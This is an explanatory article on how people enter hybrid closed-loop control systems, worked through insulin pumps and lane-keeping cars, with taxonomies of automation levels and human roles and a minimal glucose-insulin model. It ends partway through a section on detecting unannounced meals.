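# Human Input, Disturbance and Override in Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems

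## The control loop and the points where a person enters it

A closed-loop control system repeatedly measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. A household thermostat does this with room temperature. In a hybrid closed-loop system, the automatic part works the same way, but a person can give it instructions, disturb the quantity it regulates or take control from it.

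The term "hybrid closed-loop" is used mainly in the treatment of type 1 diabetes. People with the disease make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, which damages blood vessels over the years, and too much drives it low, which can cause a seizure or death within hours. Automated insulin delivery, in which an algorithm controls a pump using readings from a glucose sensor, takes over part of the dosing. A car that holds its lane while the driver keeps a hand on the wheel has the same structure, but the car industry calls this driver assistance.

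### The parts of the loop

The plant is the thing under control. A sensor measures it, a controller (the algorithm) turns the measurements into commands, and an actuator carries them out. The target is the value the controller works toward, and a disturbance is any influence on the plant that the controller did not command.

For a person with diabetes, the plant is blood glucose, together with the insulin and food that change it. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the tissue fluid, the controller runs on a phone or in the pump, and the pump is the actuator. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, describe a typical algorithm that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, then computes the infusion rate that should keep the future value within normal limits. According to the review *Closed-loop therapy*, the approved systems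 adjust delivery every 5 to 10 minutes, and most of their algorithms come from three families. Model predictive control simulates the plant forward and selects the best plan of doses. Proportional-integral-derivative control calculates the dose from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Fuzzy logic applies graded if-then rules.

In a lane-keeping car, the plant is the car's motion within its lane. A camera finds the lane markings, the controller computes a steering torque, and an electric motor in the steering applies it. The target is the middle of the lane. A crosswind or a sloping road surface is a disturbance.

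Control engineers write the plant as a differential equation:

dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

The state x includes everything about the plant's current condition that affects its future behavior. For the patient, this includes the glucose in the blood, the insulin still under the skin and the food still in the gut. For the car, it includes sideways position, heading and speed. The actuator's action is u, the disturbance is d, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The controller receives only a measurement y, which for the patient is one noisy and slightly late glucose reading. No sensor measures the food in the gut.

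Under full automation, u depends only on the measurements y and a fixed target r, so u = K(y, r), where K is the controller's rule. Nobody has to act or watch during normal operation. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as a human out of the loop, where the machine observes the state and acts independently with, at most, some initial guidance.

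### The example patient and the example car

An insulin pump delivers the same fast-acting insulin in two patterns. Basal insulin is the continuous background supply, and a bolus is a single larger dose for a meal or a high reading. Insulin on board is insulin already delivered that has yet to act. A new dose has to allow for it, because otherwise the effects of the doses add up. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

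An example patient has a glucose target of 110 mg/dL and a basal rate of 1 unit an hour. One unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, so each gram of carbohydrate eaten without insulin raises glucose by about 4.5 mg/dL. A 60 g meal is then a disturbance of 270 mg/dL, which 6 units will cancel. If the patient starts the meal at 155 mg/dL, which is 45 mg/dL above target, 1 more unit is needed. If 1 unit from an earlier bolus is still on board, it will correct that excess, and 6 units are enough.

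This arithmetic shows only where glucose ends up once food and insulin have both finished acting. It leaves out how glucose changes before then, and it treats two ratios as constant, although exercise and illness can shift them within a day.

The example car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in a lane 3.5 m wide. If the car is 1.9 m wide and centred, it has 0.8 m to spare on each side. A heading error of one degree moves it sideways at about 0.5 m/s, so it reaches the lane line in about 1.5 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², stops the car in just over four seconds and 64 m. Each second of delay before braking adds 30 m.

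### Four entry points

In a hybrid loop the two inputs to the plant each gain a human part:

u = m·K(y, r) + h

d = e + p

Here h is a command from a person, p is the part of the disturbance that people cause, and e is the rest. The mode m is 1 while automatic control is on and 0 while it is off. Real systems limit these terms and do not always add them so simply, but a person enters the loop in four places, through the target r, the command h, the disturbance p and the mode m.

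At the target entry (r), a person changes the controller's target, and the controller still does the dosing or steering. The patient might raise the target from 110 to 150 mg/dL before a run, and the driver might lower the set speed from 30 to 27 m/s. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial system, CamAPS HX, with optional functions called Boost and Ease Off, which raise or lower the intensity of the algorithm's dosing. These functions also belong at this entry because the user doesn't choose a dose.

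A bolus that the patient orders goes in at the command entry (h), as does the driver's pull on the wheel while lane-keeping stays on. Announcements, which users make to tell the controller about a coming disturbance, have no entry point of their own. A carbohydrate announcement usually leads to a bolus that the pump calculates, so it takes effect through h. Users commonly announce exercise by setting a temporary target, which changes r (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026, *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review in *Diabetologia*). Some designs in control theory give the human command a larger role than simple addition. In *Weak Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems* (2018), the controller computes a set of acceptable inputs, and the person chooses the one that drives the plant.

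The disturbance entry (p) is easy to overlook because people do not think of eating lunch as operating a machine. Its effect is easiest to see by comparing overnight results with those for the whole day. *Research gaps, challenges and opportunities in automated insulin delivery* reports that automated systems perform best overnight, when nobody is eating or exercising. MiniMed (2026), a pump manufacturer, claims up to 80% time in range over the whole day and 91% overnight for users on its recommended settings. These best-case company figures fit the same pattern, but they do not isolate the effect of disturbances, because sleep removes bolus errors as well as meals.

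In a car, the disturbance p mostly comes from somebody else, such as a driver who cuts in or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, and the only advance warning is at best a flashing indicator. With an insulin pump, the person who eats is usually the pump's user and can enter the meal beforehand.

The mode entry (m) determines whether the controller acts. A patient can put a pump into manual mode, and a driver who presses the brake pedal normally cancels cruise control. Ngabonziza and colleagues give the example of automatic braking that a person can enable or disable. When m is 0, the equation reduces to u = h, and the person is the only controller. A person can override the controller through m or through h, as when a driver turns the wheel hard enough to overpower the steering motor while the system is still on.

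### Hours and seconds

Insulin infused under the skin takes some minutes to start working, acts most strongly an hour or more later, and keeps working for several hours. Lal and colleagues identify this delay and duration as a limit on every insulin-only system. If the user doesn't announce a meal, the controller has to raise delivery quickly when glucose climbs and then cut it quickly as the climb ends, because much of the insulin already delivered has yet to act.

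Suppose the example patient announces 60 g, receives 6 units and then eats only 20 g. The food needs 2 units. The other 4 are enough to lower glucose by 180 mg/dL, and it started at 110, so the patient would be dangerously low long before the insulin finished acting. The controller can stop the basal supply, but at 1 unit an hour that takes four hours to offset the surplus, and the first hour recovers only 45 mg/dL. The controller can do no more, because a pump cannot remove insulin and so u cannot fall below zero.

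Apart from the body's own defences, the only remaining way to raise glucose is p, the patient eating another 40 g of carbohydrate. In an insulin-only system, the person who disturbs the plant must therefore also raise glucose when the controller cannot. The dual-hormone systems that Lal and colleagues discuss add glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so the controller can act in both directions.

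Brakes act within a second and release about as fast, and steering left cancels steering right. A wrong input to the car can nearly always be reversed in principle, if someone notices it in the second and a half before the car reaches the line. An insulin controller makes a decision every five minutes, during which the example car covers 9 km. The patient has far longer to notice a wrong bolus but can do much less to undo it.

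### What "hybrid" and "fully closed loop" mean

In diabetes care, "hybrid" describes a system that combines automatic control with input from a person. *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* says the name reflects the individual's continuing need to announce carbohydrates to the device. Lal and colleagues use the term for systems that automate basal adjustments and occasional corrections but depend on manual input for key events.

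In control theory, a "hybrid system" is one whose state partly changes smoothly and partly jumps, whether or not a person is involved. A thermostat with its heater is one, since the temperature drifts and the heater switches on or off. An insulin loop with a user also fits this definition, because glucose changes continuously and m jumps. Ngabonziza and colleagues propose modeling the two parts separately, using differential equations for the glucose and a Markov chain (a table of probabilities for what comes next) for the user's habits. They use the chain to find sequences likely enough to be worth simulating. In their example, the user exercises straight after a meal, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so the prescribed bolus turns out too large.

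"Fully closed loop" has no settled meaning, even within diabetes care. Lal and colleagues find that some people apply it to any system that works without meal announcements or manual boluses, others only to systems that need no user input, and others only to systems with no human involvement in operation or oversight. Under the strictest definition, a system that handles meals without input but needs the user to announce exercise is still hybrid. The reviewers avoid the ambiguity by writing "AID without meal announcement", where AID stands for automated insulin delivery.

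They also lay out the road to full automation from the user's side, as a series of steps:

| Step | What the system does | What the user must still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Pump with glucose sensor | Shows glucose continuously | Lows, highs, meals, exercise and other changes in insulin sensitivity, equipment failure |
| Low-glucose suspend | Withholds insulin when it detects or predicts a low | Highs, meals, exercise and sensitivity changes, equipment failure |
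| Hybrid closed loop | Also raises insulin delivery for highs | Announcing meals, exercise and sensitivity changes; equipment failure |
| AID without meal announcement | Also delivers enough insulin for meals | Exercise and sensitivity changes, equipment failure |
| AID without any announcement | Also copes with exercise, stress and illness | Equipment failure |
| Fully closed loop | Runs for days at a time without attention | Occasional equipment failure |

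In the first row, only the patient closes the loop, by checking the reading and dosing. The last two rows differ mainly in how often the user has to think about the equipment. In both, someone still has to replace a blocked infusion set.

Manufacturers stop at different rows. In January 2026 the British company CamDiab announced European approval of an algorithm it called fully closed-loop. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) defines the term as removing carbohydrate counting and pre-meal insulin. The product, CamAPS Liberty, is a mode that users switch on and off, and Diabetes-Kids' *CamAPS Liberty* reports that Boost, Ease-off, a button for adding a meal and manual insulin all remain available. The routine meal bolus is therefore no longer part of h, but the person can still use every entry point.

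Diabeloop, a competitor, is more sparing with the phrase. Its DBLG2 algorithm also works without mandatory meal announcements, though, as PMLive reports, possibly with poorer glucose control than when users announce every meal. The company nonetheless keeps "full closed-loop" for delivery without any user intervention, which it describes as a vision still ahead. (DBLG2 gained American clearance in December 2025, so the statement by Lal and colleagues that no manufacturer had clearance for use without meal announcements was already out of date when their review appeared on 19 January.)

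Insulet, another pump maker, adds the condition that nobody, including clinicians, has to choose initial settings or adjust them later, according to MedTech Dive. This is separate from whether users have to announce meals. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, says the iLet pump starts from the user's body weight alone and needs no other dosing parameters, but its users still announce each meal as small, medium or large.

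Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports on a roadmap by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D and colleagues, published on 9 October 2026, that proposes a common definition of a fully closed-loop system tied to results. The system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity. It must keep glucose below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time, and between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than 50% of the time in the lowest class, 70% in the middle class and 90% in the highest. The 50% threshold corresponds to roughly 70% on the ordinary time-in-range measure. Trials must also show that distress and quality of life improve among participants who started with poor scores.

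The word "mandatory" is important in that definition. HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) notes that the consensus allows for patients who still want to bolus for meals. A loop can therefore count as fully closed while still accepting user commands, provided that its performance does not depend on them.

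## The roles a person can have

The four entry points identify which signal a person changes, but not what prompted the change. A driver who brakes after spotting a hazard and one who brakes because a warning sounded both switch cruise control off, but only the first had to be watching the road. People in a hybrid loop can have five roles, which differ mainly in who starts the interaction and who has to notice a problem.

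| | Supervisor | Source of direct input | Overrider | Source of disturbance | Decision-maker on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal changed** | None while watching | h or r | m, or h if strong enough to overpower the controller | p | h, r or m; sometimes the measurement y |
| **Who starts it** | The person | The person | The person | The person, often without thinking of the machine | The machine |
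| **Who must notice trouble** | The person | The person, when choosing the command | The person, sometimes with an alarm to help | The controller, from its measurements | The machine |
| **Time available** | Pump: minutes to hours. Car: a second or two | The person picks the moment | Whatever remains before harm occurs | As long as the plant takes to respond | As long as the machine can safely wait |
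| **Whose command prevails** | The controller's | Both, combined within limits | The person's | The controller's, since the person gives none | The person's, on the point in question |
| **Medical example** | Checks the glucose reading to see whether the pump is coping | Orders a meal bolus | Suspends insulin delivery | Eats a snack without announcing it | Confirms a bolus that the pump suggests after detecting a probable missed meal |
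| **Driving example** | Watches the road while the car steers and keeps its speed | Pulls gently on the wheel to pass wide of a lorry | Brakes, which cancels cruise control | Cuts in front of the car | Confirms a lane change that the car proposes |
| **Typical failure** | Looks away and notices too late | Gives a command of the wrong size or at the wrong time | Acts too late, or forgets that automatic control is now off | Changes the plant faster than the actuator can correct it | Approves without checking |

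When supervisors act, they take on another role, usually overrider or source of direct input. While they only watch, they do not change the output. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that watching still has value, because the supervisor would have stopped a bad output.

A decision-maker on request can ignore the system between requests, but cannot prevent a failure if the system doesn't detect the problem, because it then makes no request. A low-glucose alarm partly shifts a patient from supervising to this role, but only to the extent that the alarm is reliable.

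Some requests are for information that corrects the measurement y. For example, a car may prompt someone to say whether a traffic light is red, or a pump may require a finger-prick reading before it continues automatic dosing. The equations for the hybrid loop have no term for this correction because they assume that all measurements come from sensors.

The last row of the table lists what the person does wrong, but the cause of a failure often lies elsewhere. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of systems with human involvement into five groups: the machine's components, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Insufficient reaction time and late notification count as workflow failures, so braking too late after a late warning belongs in a different group from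 being too tired to respond, though the crash may look the same.

### Scales of machine authority

The best-known classification of automation comes from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer on ten levels. People now mostly cite the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000:

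1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
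9. The computer acts and determines for itself whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Levels 2 to 5 make fairly fine distinctions within the role of decision-maker on request. Level 6 describes an override with a deadline, and levels 7 to 9 differ in how much a supervisor can find out. The scale does not include people who disturb the plant. Except at level 6, it also does not account for how long a person has to act, so a patient who has an hour to correct a dose and a driver who has one second to correct the steering can be on the same level.

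Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the step from 5 to 6 as one more increment, although the person's role changes in kind. At level 5 nothing happens until the person approves it, whereas at level 6 the process runs unless someone stops it. Suppose the example pump proposes 6 units for a meal and the patient has fallen asleep before eating. At level 5 the pump gives no bolus, but at level 6 it delivers all 6 units, with no food to balance them.

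Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. This suits an insulin pump, which takes readings, predicts glucose and delivers insulin with hardly any help but still needs the patient for some decisions. However, the decision function then has two levels, because the controller sets the basal rate at about level 7 or 8, while the meal bolus waits for approval at level 5. To be useful, a level therefore has to describe a particular decision, such as the size of the meal bolus.

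A single scale also implies that the more a machine does, the less a person does. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 robotics papers and found that 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 papers, the definition involved how far the robot ran without a human operator. They propose measuring human involvement and robot involvement separately. A remote-controlled robot then has high human involvement and low robot involvement, while a drone swarm can have high levels of both. Insulin delivery supports their case, because a patient who announces a meal does more than one who doesn't, yet the controller adjusts the basal rate every few minutes for both.

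It is less clear that levels can predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They also agree that research should move from constrained, artificial tasks toward the problems that designers of real systems face. The ten levels remain a handy way to specify who approves what, but finding out whether people will approve carelessly requires testing.

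### In, on and out of the loop

Many writers replace the ten levels with three positions, which Chiodo and colleagues define in the usual way. A person in the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, a person on the loop supervises it and intervenes when necessary, and a person out of the loop does neither.

Baum and Laux show how loosely researchers apply these terms. In computer science, "human-in-the-loop" can describe both someone who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The learning system needs the labeller to supply its labels, but the hiring algorithm produces its recommendation whether or not the manager looks at it. They chose not to survey the literature, so their paper illustrates the inconsistency without measuring how common it is.

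They solve this by defining the positions by cause. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. The example patient is therefore in the loop for a meal bolus that needs confirmation and on the loop for basal insulin.

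The two papers still differ on a simple case, in which the pump proposes 6 units and the patient can only accept or refuse. For Baum and Laux, the patient is in the loop, because no dose follows without consent. Chiodo and colleagues class a choice only between proceeding and stopping as "trivial monitoring" and match it to a person on the loop, because the patient can block the dose but cannot change it. If the patient can enter a different dose for the pump to deliver, Chiodo and colleagues call the arrangement "endpoint action". Their third category, "involved interaction", covers repeated exchanges in which the person's answers affect what the machine does next.

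Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because each exchange adds human judgment and reveals something about what the machine is doing. This is doubtful for insulin, because every announcement is also work for the patient and another chance to enter a wrong number. Manufacturers are trying to remove announcements for this reason.

The causal test is useful because it can be applied to each decision separately. Baum and Laux apply it to a car that needs confirmation for lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. They also describe an asynchronous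 form, in which someone reviews past decisions and changes how the system will behave in future, as a clinic does when it reads a month of pump data and adjusts the patient's settings.

However, the test does not account for a person as a source of disturbance. Someone who eats a sandwich is neither performing a necessary step in the dosing decision nor checking it, but the sandwich affects that decision more than anything else that afternoon.

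### Driving levels and Koopman's roles

Carmakers and regulators mostly use the six levels of driving automation set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) names the levels, and a chart (SAE International, 2021) summarises what the features do at each. The last column below adds what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

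| Level | Name | What the feature does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or assists for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the car requests it |
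| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

The example car is at Level 1 if it automates only lane-keeping, and at Level 2 if it also controls its speed. The 2021 revision named Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems", as the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The revision also clarified the role of the "fallback-ready user", who must be able to take over at Level 3.

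The scale clearly marks the step from Level 2 to Level 3, which is the most important one for a person in the driver's seat. At that step, responsibility for detecting trouble moves from the driver to the car, which must then request the driver's help.

It does much less for everyone else. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argued in July 2026 that almost nothing about human involvement follows from an SAE level. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, points out that companies advertise features as Level 4 although people sometimes drive the cars manually during testing, advise them remotely, or go out to rescue them when they get stuck. The levels divide the task of driving between a human driver and the machine. Koopman wants to describe every job on which safe operation depends, so he lists six roles, each of which someone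 can fill on site or remotely:

- An operator continuously controls at least one part of the motion, such as the steering.
- A supervisor watches and intervenes without waiting for a request.
- A decider answers a specific question from the machine or approves its plan.
- A responder deals with an open-ended problem, such as a crash or a stuck vehicle.
- A standby person waits, alert enough to take on another role in time.
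- A maintainer charges, cleans, checks and repairs the equipment.

Koopman distinguishes a supervisor from a decider by who is supposed to notice the problem. The five-role table also has a row for this. He distinguishes a decider from a responder by the question the person has to answer, which is "Is that light red or green?" for a decider and "What do I do now?" for a responder.

Koopman's criticism is right about Level 4, where the level stays the same whether a company has a large remote staff or none. It goes too far if applied to the lower levels, since a driver who knows whether a car is at Level 2 or Level 3 knows whether it is safe to stop watching. SAE's 2021 revision also defines a remote assistant and a remote driver, as Autonomous Vehicle International noted, but it keeps these roles separate from the levels.

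Koopman also rejects the robotaxi industry's position that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety. He argues that a company would have no reason to request an answer that couldn't affect the vehicle's behavior. If an answer can change what the vehicle does, a careless one can contribute to a crash. This seems correct, but it leaves open how to divide blame between the assistant and the company that set the time limit and chose the camera view.

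He takes all his examples from driving but expects the roles to apply to nearly all AI systems that act physically. Most of them apply to an insulin pump. A parent sleeping beside a phone that will sound an alarm is on standby, someone who gives emergency glucagon is a responder, and the patient who replaces a blocked infusion set is a maintainer. These three roles are missing from the five-role table, which covers only what people do to the loop while it is running.

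A patient who orders a meal bolus has none of Koopman's six roles. The patient isn't controlling anything continuously, correcting the controller's mistake or answering a request. Eating the meal doesn't fit any of the roles either. Koopman defined them for people who keep a vehicle working, whereas a pump's user is also the person whose body it regulates.

### Two meanings of supervision

Koopman's supervisor watches the machine all the time, but an older tradition uses the term "supervisory control" for a different job. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines the term in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control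 loop through its own sensors and actuators. In the broad sense, the computer may turn the person's commands into detailed actions, or combine data into a display, without closing a loop itself.

The term "supervisory control" comes from the workplace, where a manager gives general instructions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a five-step cycle in which the person plans, instructs the computer, monitors it while making small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. Monitoring and adjusting form a short inner cycle. Intervening leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning leads back to planning after an even longer one. Most of the person's activity is intermittent, and it involves more thinking than physical control.

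Pump users do supervisory control in this sense. The example patient and a clinician plan the settings. The patient then enters them, checks the phone a few times a day and takes over if something goes wrong. After a week of high morning readings, the patient might decide that breakfast needs more insulin per gram of carbohydrate. In the five-role table, instructing the controller counts as direct input, monitoring it as supervision and intervening as override.

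In partial driving automation, one step of this cycle, monitoring, becomes continuous. The driver of a Level 2 car has little to plan and few instructions to give, but has to watch constantly. The example car can drift to the lane line in about 1.5 seconds, so a two-second glance at a phone is too long. A pump user who checks once an hour misses eleven of every twelve five-minute readings, but will usually still have time to deal with a rise in glucose. People are poor at prolonged watching, so it matters whether a system needs continuous or occasional supervision.

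The two supervisors also differ in what they can see. A driver looks through the windscreen and can notice a faded lane marking that the camera has misread, but has very little time to react. A pump user has more time but relies on the same glucose sensor as the controller. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, the controller gives too much insulin and the display makes the dose look reasonable. The user can detect the error only by feeling the symptoms of low glucose or doing a finger-prick test.

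Baum and Laux describe a subtler loss of independence. In their hypothetical example, an intensive care clinician oversees an AI early-warning system and can override its priorities. After long use, the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger comes to depend on the system's predictions. The clinician can still overrule the system, but is less likely to notice a kind of deterioration that it regularly misses. Baum and Laux leave measuring this effect to later research.

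Sheridan and Hennessy also conclude that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set its subgoals. By that standard, a pump that needs no announcements is still open where the target r enters, because someone has to choose its value of 110 mg/dL.

### A pump user's day and a driver's trip

At 7:30 the example patient announces a 60 g breakfast, confirms 6 units and eats. The patient has given direct input through h and, by eating, caused a disturbance through p. The patient has also been in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, because the pump waited for the confirmation. Glancing at the phone an hour later is supervision. It is a weak check on the announcement, because someone who mistook 40 g for 60 g at breakfast has no better estimate when looking at the graph.

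Baum and Laux regard this double role, in which one person both takes part in a process and oversees it, as a problem for designers. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level, or having the system show the person where independent evidence disagrees. A pump user's clinic can be the reviewer, but only weeks later.

At 10:30 the patient eats 20 g of biscuits in a meeting and forgets about them. The biscuits will raise glucose from 110 to 200 mg/dL and need 2 units of insulin. The controller detects the rise and delivers 1 extra unit. At 11:15 the display shows 165 mg/dL and rising. The patient decides that the pump isn't controlling the rise and injects 2 units with an insulin pen.

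For the controller, the injection is another disturbance, although the patient thinks of it as an override. The pump is still dosing and has no record of the injection, so its figure for insulin on board is 2 units too low. The patient has now received 3 units for the biscuits instead of 2, which would bring glucose down to 65 mg/dL. To prevent this, the controller would have to withhold an hour's basal insulin, and it can start only once the readings show that glucose is falling. If the patient had ordered the same 2 units through the pump, the dose would have been direct input, and the controller could have allowed for it at once.

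A patient raises the target to 150 mg/dL before an evening run. The change is direct input through r, and the run is a disturbance. That night the glucose sensor stops transmitting, so the pump sounds an alarm and switches to a preset basal rate, as pumps commonly do. If the patient sleeps through the alarm, nobody is measuring or correcting glucose, although the pump is still delivering insulin and the patient believes the algorithm is controlling the dose. Sheridan and Hennessy warned more generally that people who see and act only through a computer may not know whether it is working in a closed loop.

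A driver changes roles faster. In town, the driver of the example car does everything and is an operator in Koopman's terms. On the motorway, the driver sets cruise control to 30 m/s, then steers by hand and supervises the speed. When lane-keeping is also on, the driver supervises both. A gentle pull on the wheel to give a lorry more room is direct input. When the car proposes to overtake and waits for confirmation, the driver becomes a decision-maker on request for a few seconds, but must still watch the road as a supervisor.

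While lane-keeping is on, the driver reaches for a bottle on the back seat and leans a forearm on the wheel. The steering sensor measures only torque, so it can't distinguish this from a deliberate pull. If the torque is small, the driver is a source of disturbance. In many cars, a larger torque makes the lane-keeping give way or switch off, and the driver has then overridden the system without meaning to. A chime may sound, but if the driver doesn't hear it and keeps looking at the back seat, the car drifts toward the line with nobody steering.

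## Meals, exercise and other disturbances caused by people

Unannounced food, such as the example patient's biscuits, moves glucose away from its target without changing how the body responds to insulin. Exercise moves glucose and also changes that response, so a dose that was right at noon can be too large by one o'clock.

### The minimal model with a meal term

Researchers often describe glucose and insulin with the "minimal model", a pair of differential equations with few enough constants to estimate from one person's data. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, use a version that includes meals:

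dG/dt = −[p1 + X(t)]·G(t) + p1·Gb + Ra(t)/VG

dX/dt = −p2·X(t) + p3·[I(t) − Ib]

- G is the concentration of glucose in the blood, and Gb is its baseline value.
- I is the concentration of insulin in the blood, and Ib is its baseline value.
- X is the effect of the extra insulin on glucose, which starts at zero.
- Ra is the rate at which glucose from food enters the blood, per kilogram of body weight.
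- VG is the volume, also per kilogram, through which that glucose spreads.
- p1 is the rate at which glucose returns to baseline without any extra insulin.
- p2 is the rate at which the effect of insulin fades.
- p3 determines how quickly extra insulin builds up that effect.

The constants p1, p2 and p3 have nothing to do with the disturbance p, which in this model is the meal term Ra. Over a whole meal, Ra adds up to the carbohydrate absorbed divided by body weight, and dividing by VG turns that amount into a concentration. (Ngabonziza and colleagues label VG as the distribution volume of insulin, but it divides a flow of glucose, so it has to be the volume for glucose.)

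The pump affects glucose only through I. Insulin infused under the skin must first reach the blood, which takes further equations to describe, and X then follows I with another delay. If p2 is 0.02 per minute, for example, X takes about 35 minutes to complete half its response to a sudden rise in insulin. If the insulin level then stays constant, X settles at p3/p2 times the amount by which insulin exceeds its baseline. Multiplying p3/p2 by VG gives the patient's insulin sensitivity.

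### An unannounced 60 g meal

Based on the example patient's dosing ratios, a 60 g meal with only basal insulin would raise glucose by about 270 mg/dL, to 380 mg/dL. In the minimal model, the peak would be lower and glucose would drift back over some hours, because the p1 term pulls it toward baseline as long as basal insulin continues.

If the patient announces a meal that needs 6 units of insulin, the pump can deliver them before glucose rises. Otherwise, the controller has to infer the meal from the sensor readings. Suppose the gut absorbs the food evenly over three hours, raising glucose by 1.5 mg/dL a minute. After 15 minutes, glucose has risen by about 22 mg/dL, which is hard to distinguish from sensor error, and the reading lags blood glucose by a few minutes. After 30 minutes, the rise is 45 mg/dL, which justifies only 1 of the 6 units.

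The obvious remedy is to raise the gain, which is the size of the controller's response to a given error. Take a simple controller that calculates how much insulin would correct the present reading, multiplies that by the gain and keeps the resulting amount on board. Assume that each dose produces 63% of its effect in the first 90 minutes. The meal then has these results:

| Gain | Highest glucose (mg/dL) | Extra insulin delivered (units) | Final glucose if basal insulin continues (mg/dL) |
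|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | 6.0 | 110 |
| 2 | 176 | 7.5 | 44 |
| 3 | 155 | 8.0 | 20 |

At a gain of 1, the controller delivers the right total amount of insulin but delivers it late, so glucose stays above 180 mg/dL for more than two and a half hours. Doubling the gain to 2 keeps glucose from rising above the target range, but by the time the meal is fully absorbed, the patient has received 1.5 units too much insulin.

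In this idealised case, at a gain of 2, the controller would prevent the low if it began withholding basal insulin as soon as the last of the food had entered the blood. A real controller has less margin because insulin under the skin starts working more slowly than the calculation assumes.

Commercial systems have mostly remained conservative. Ngabonziza and colleagues report in their paper on personalised models that users still spend significant time with high glucose after meals, in proportion to how much they eat.

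OpenAPS, an open-source algorithm built by people with diabetes, delivers "supermicroboluses", which Lal and colleagues describe as small boluses combined with a cut in the basal rate. This shifts insulin earlier instead of only adding more. A companion feature raises delivery when glucose climbs unexpectedly, even if the user has entered no carbohydrate. They point out that such a fast controller needs safeguards against sensor noise and glucose rises unrelated to food.

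### When the plant's response changes

Exercise makes each unit of insulin lower glucose more. In the minimal model, this is an increase in p3, and therefore in insulin sensitivity. A meal changes only Ra, so the controller can correct for it using its existing dosing ratios, but those ratios are wrong after exercise.

Suppose the patient announces a 60 g lunch, receives 6 units of insulin and starts cycling while 4 of them are still active. Normally those 4 units would lower glucose by 180 mg/dL, and the food still in the gut would offset that drop. If cycling makes each unit 50% stronger, they lower glucose by 270 mg/dL. Without the body's own defences or another 20 g of carbohydrate, the extra 90 mg/dL drop would take glucose from 110 to 20 mg/dL.

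Lal and colleagues note that users of systems without meal announcements can easily forget to report exercise, since they exercise less often than they eat. They also suspect that these systems may encourage healthier eating, because they perform better when users eat fewer and smaller meals, but may discourage exercise, because it requires extra steps on the phone. They cite no trial that measured these effects. Developers hope to remove the extra steps by detecting activity with wearable sensors.

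A trailer changes a car in much the same way. Suppose the example car weighs 1,500 kg and the driver hitches up a 750 kg trailer without brakes. Brakes that slowed the car at 7 m/s² now slow the car and trailer at 4.7 m/s², and the stopping distance from 30 m/s grows from 64 m to 96 m. If an automatic system starts braking 64 m from an obstacle, which would be enough for the car alone, the car hits it at about 17 m/s (62 km/h).

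The driver's forearm on the wheel is more like a meal. The forearm pushes the car sideways but does not change how the car responds to steering, so the lane-keeping system can correct for it as long as the system's motor is strong enough and stays on.

### Detecting a meal that nobody announced

A controller can estimate unannounced food by rearranging the first equation of the minimal model:

Ra = VG·[dG/dt + (p1 + X)·G − p1·Gb]

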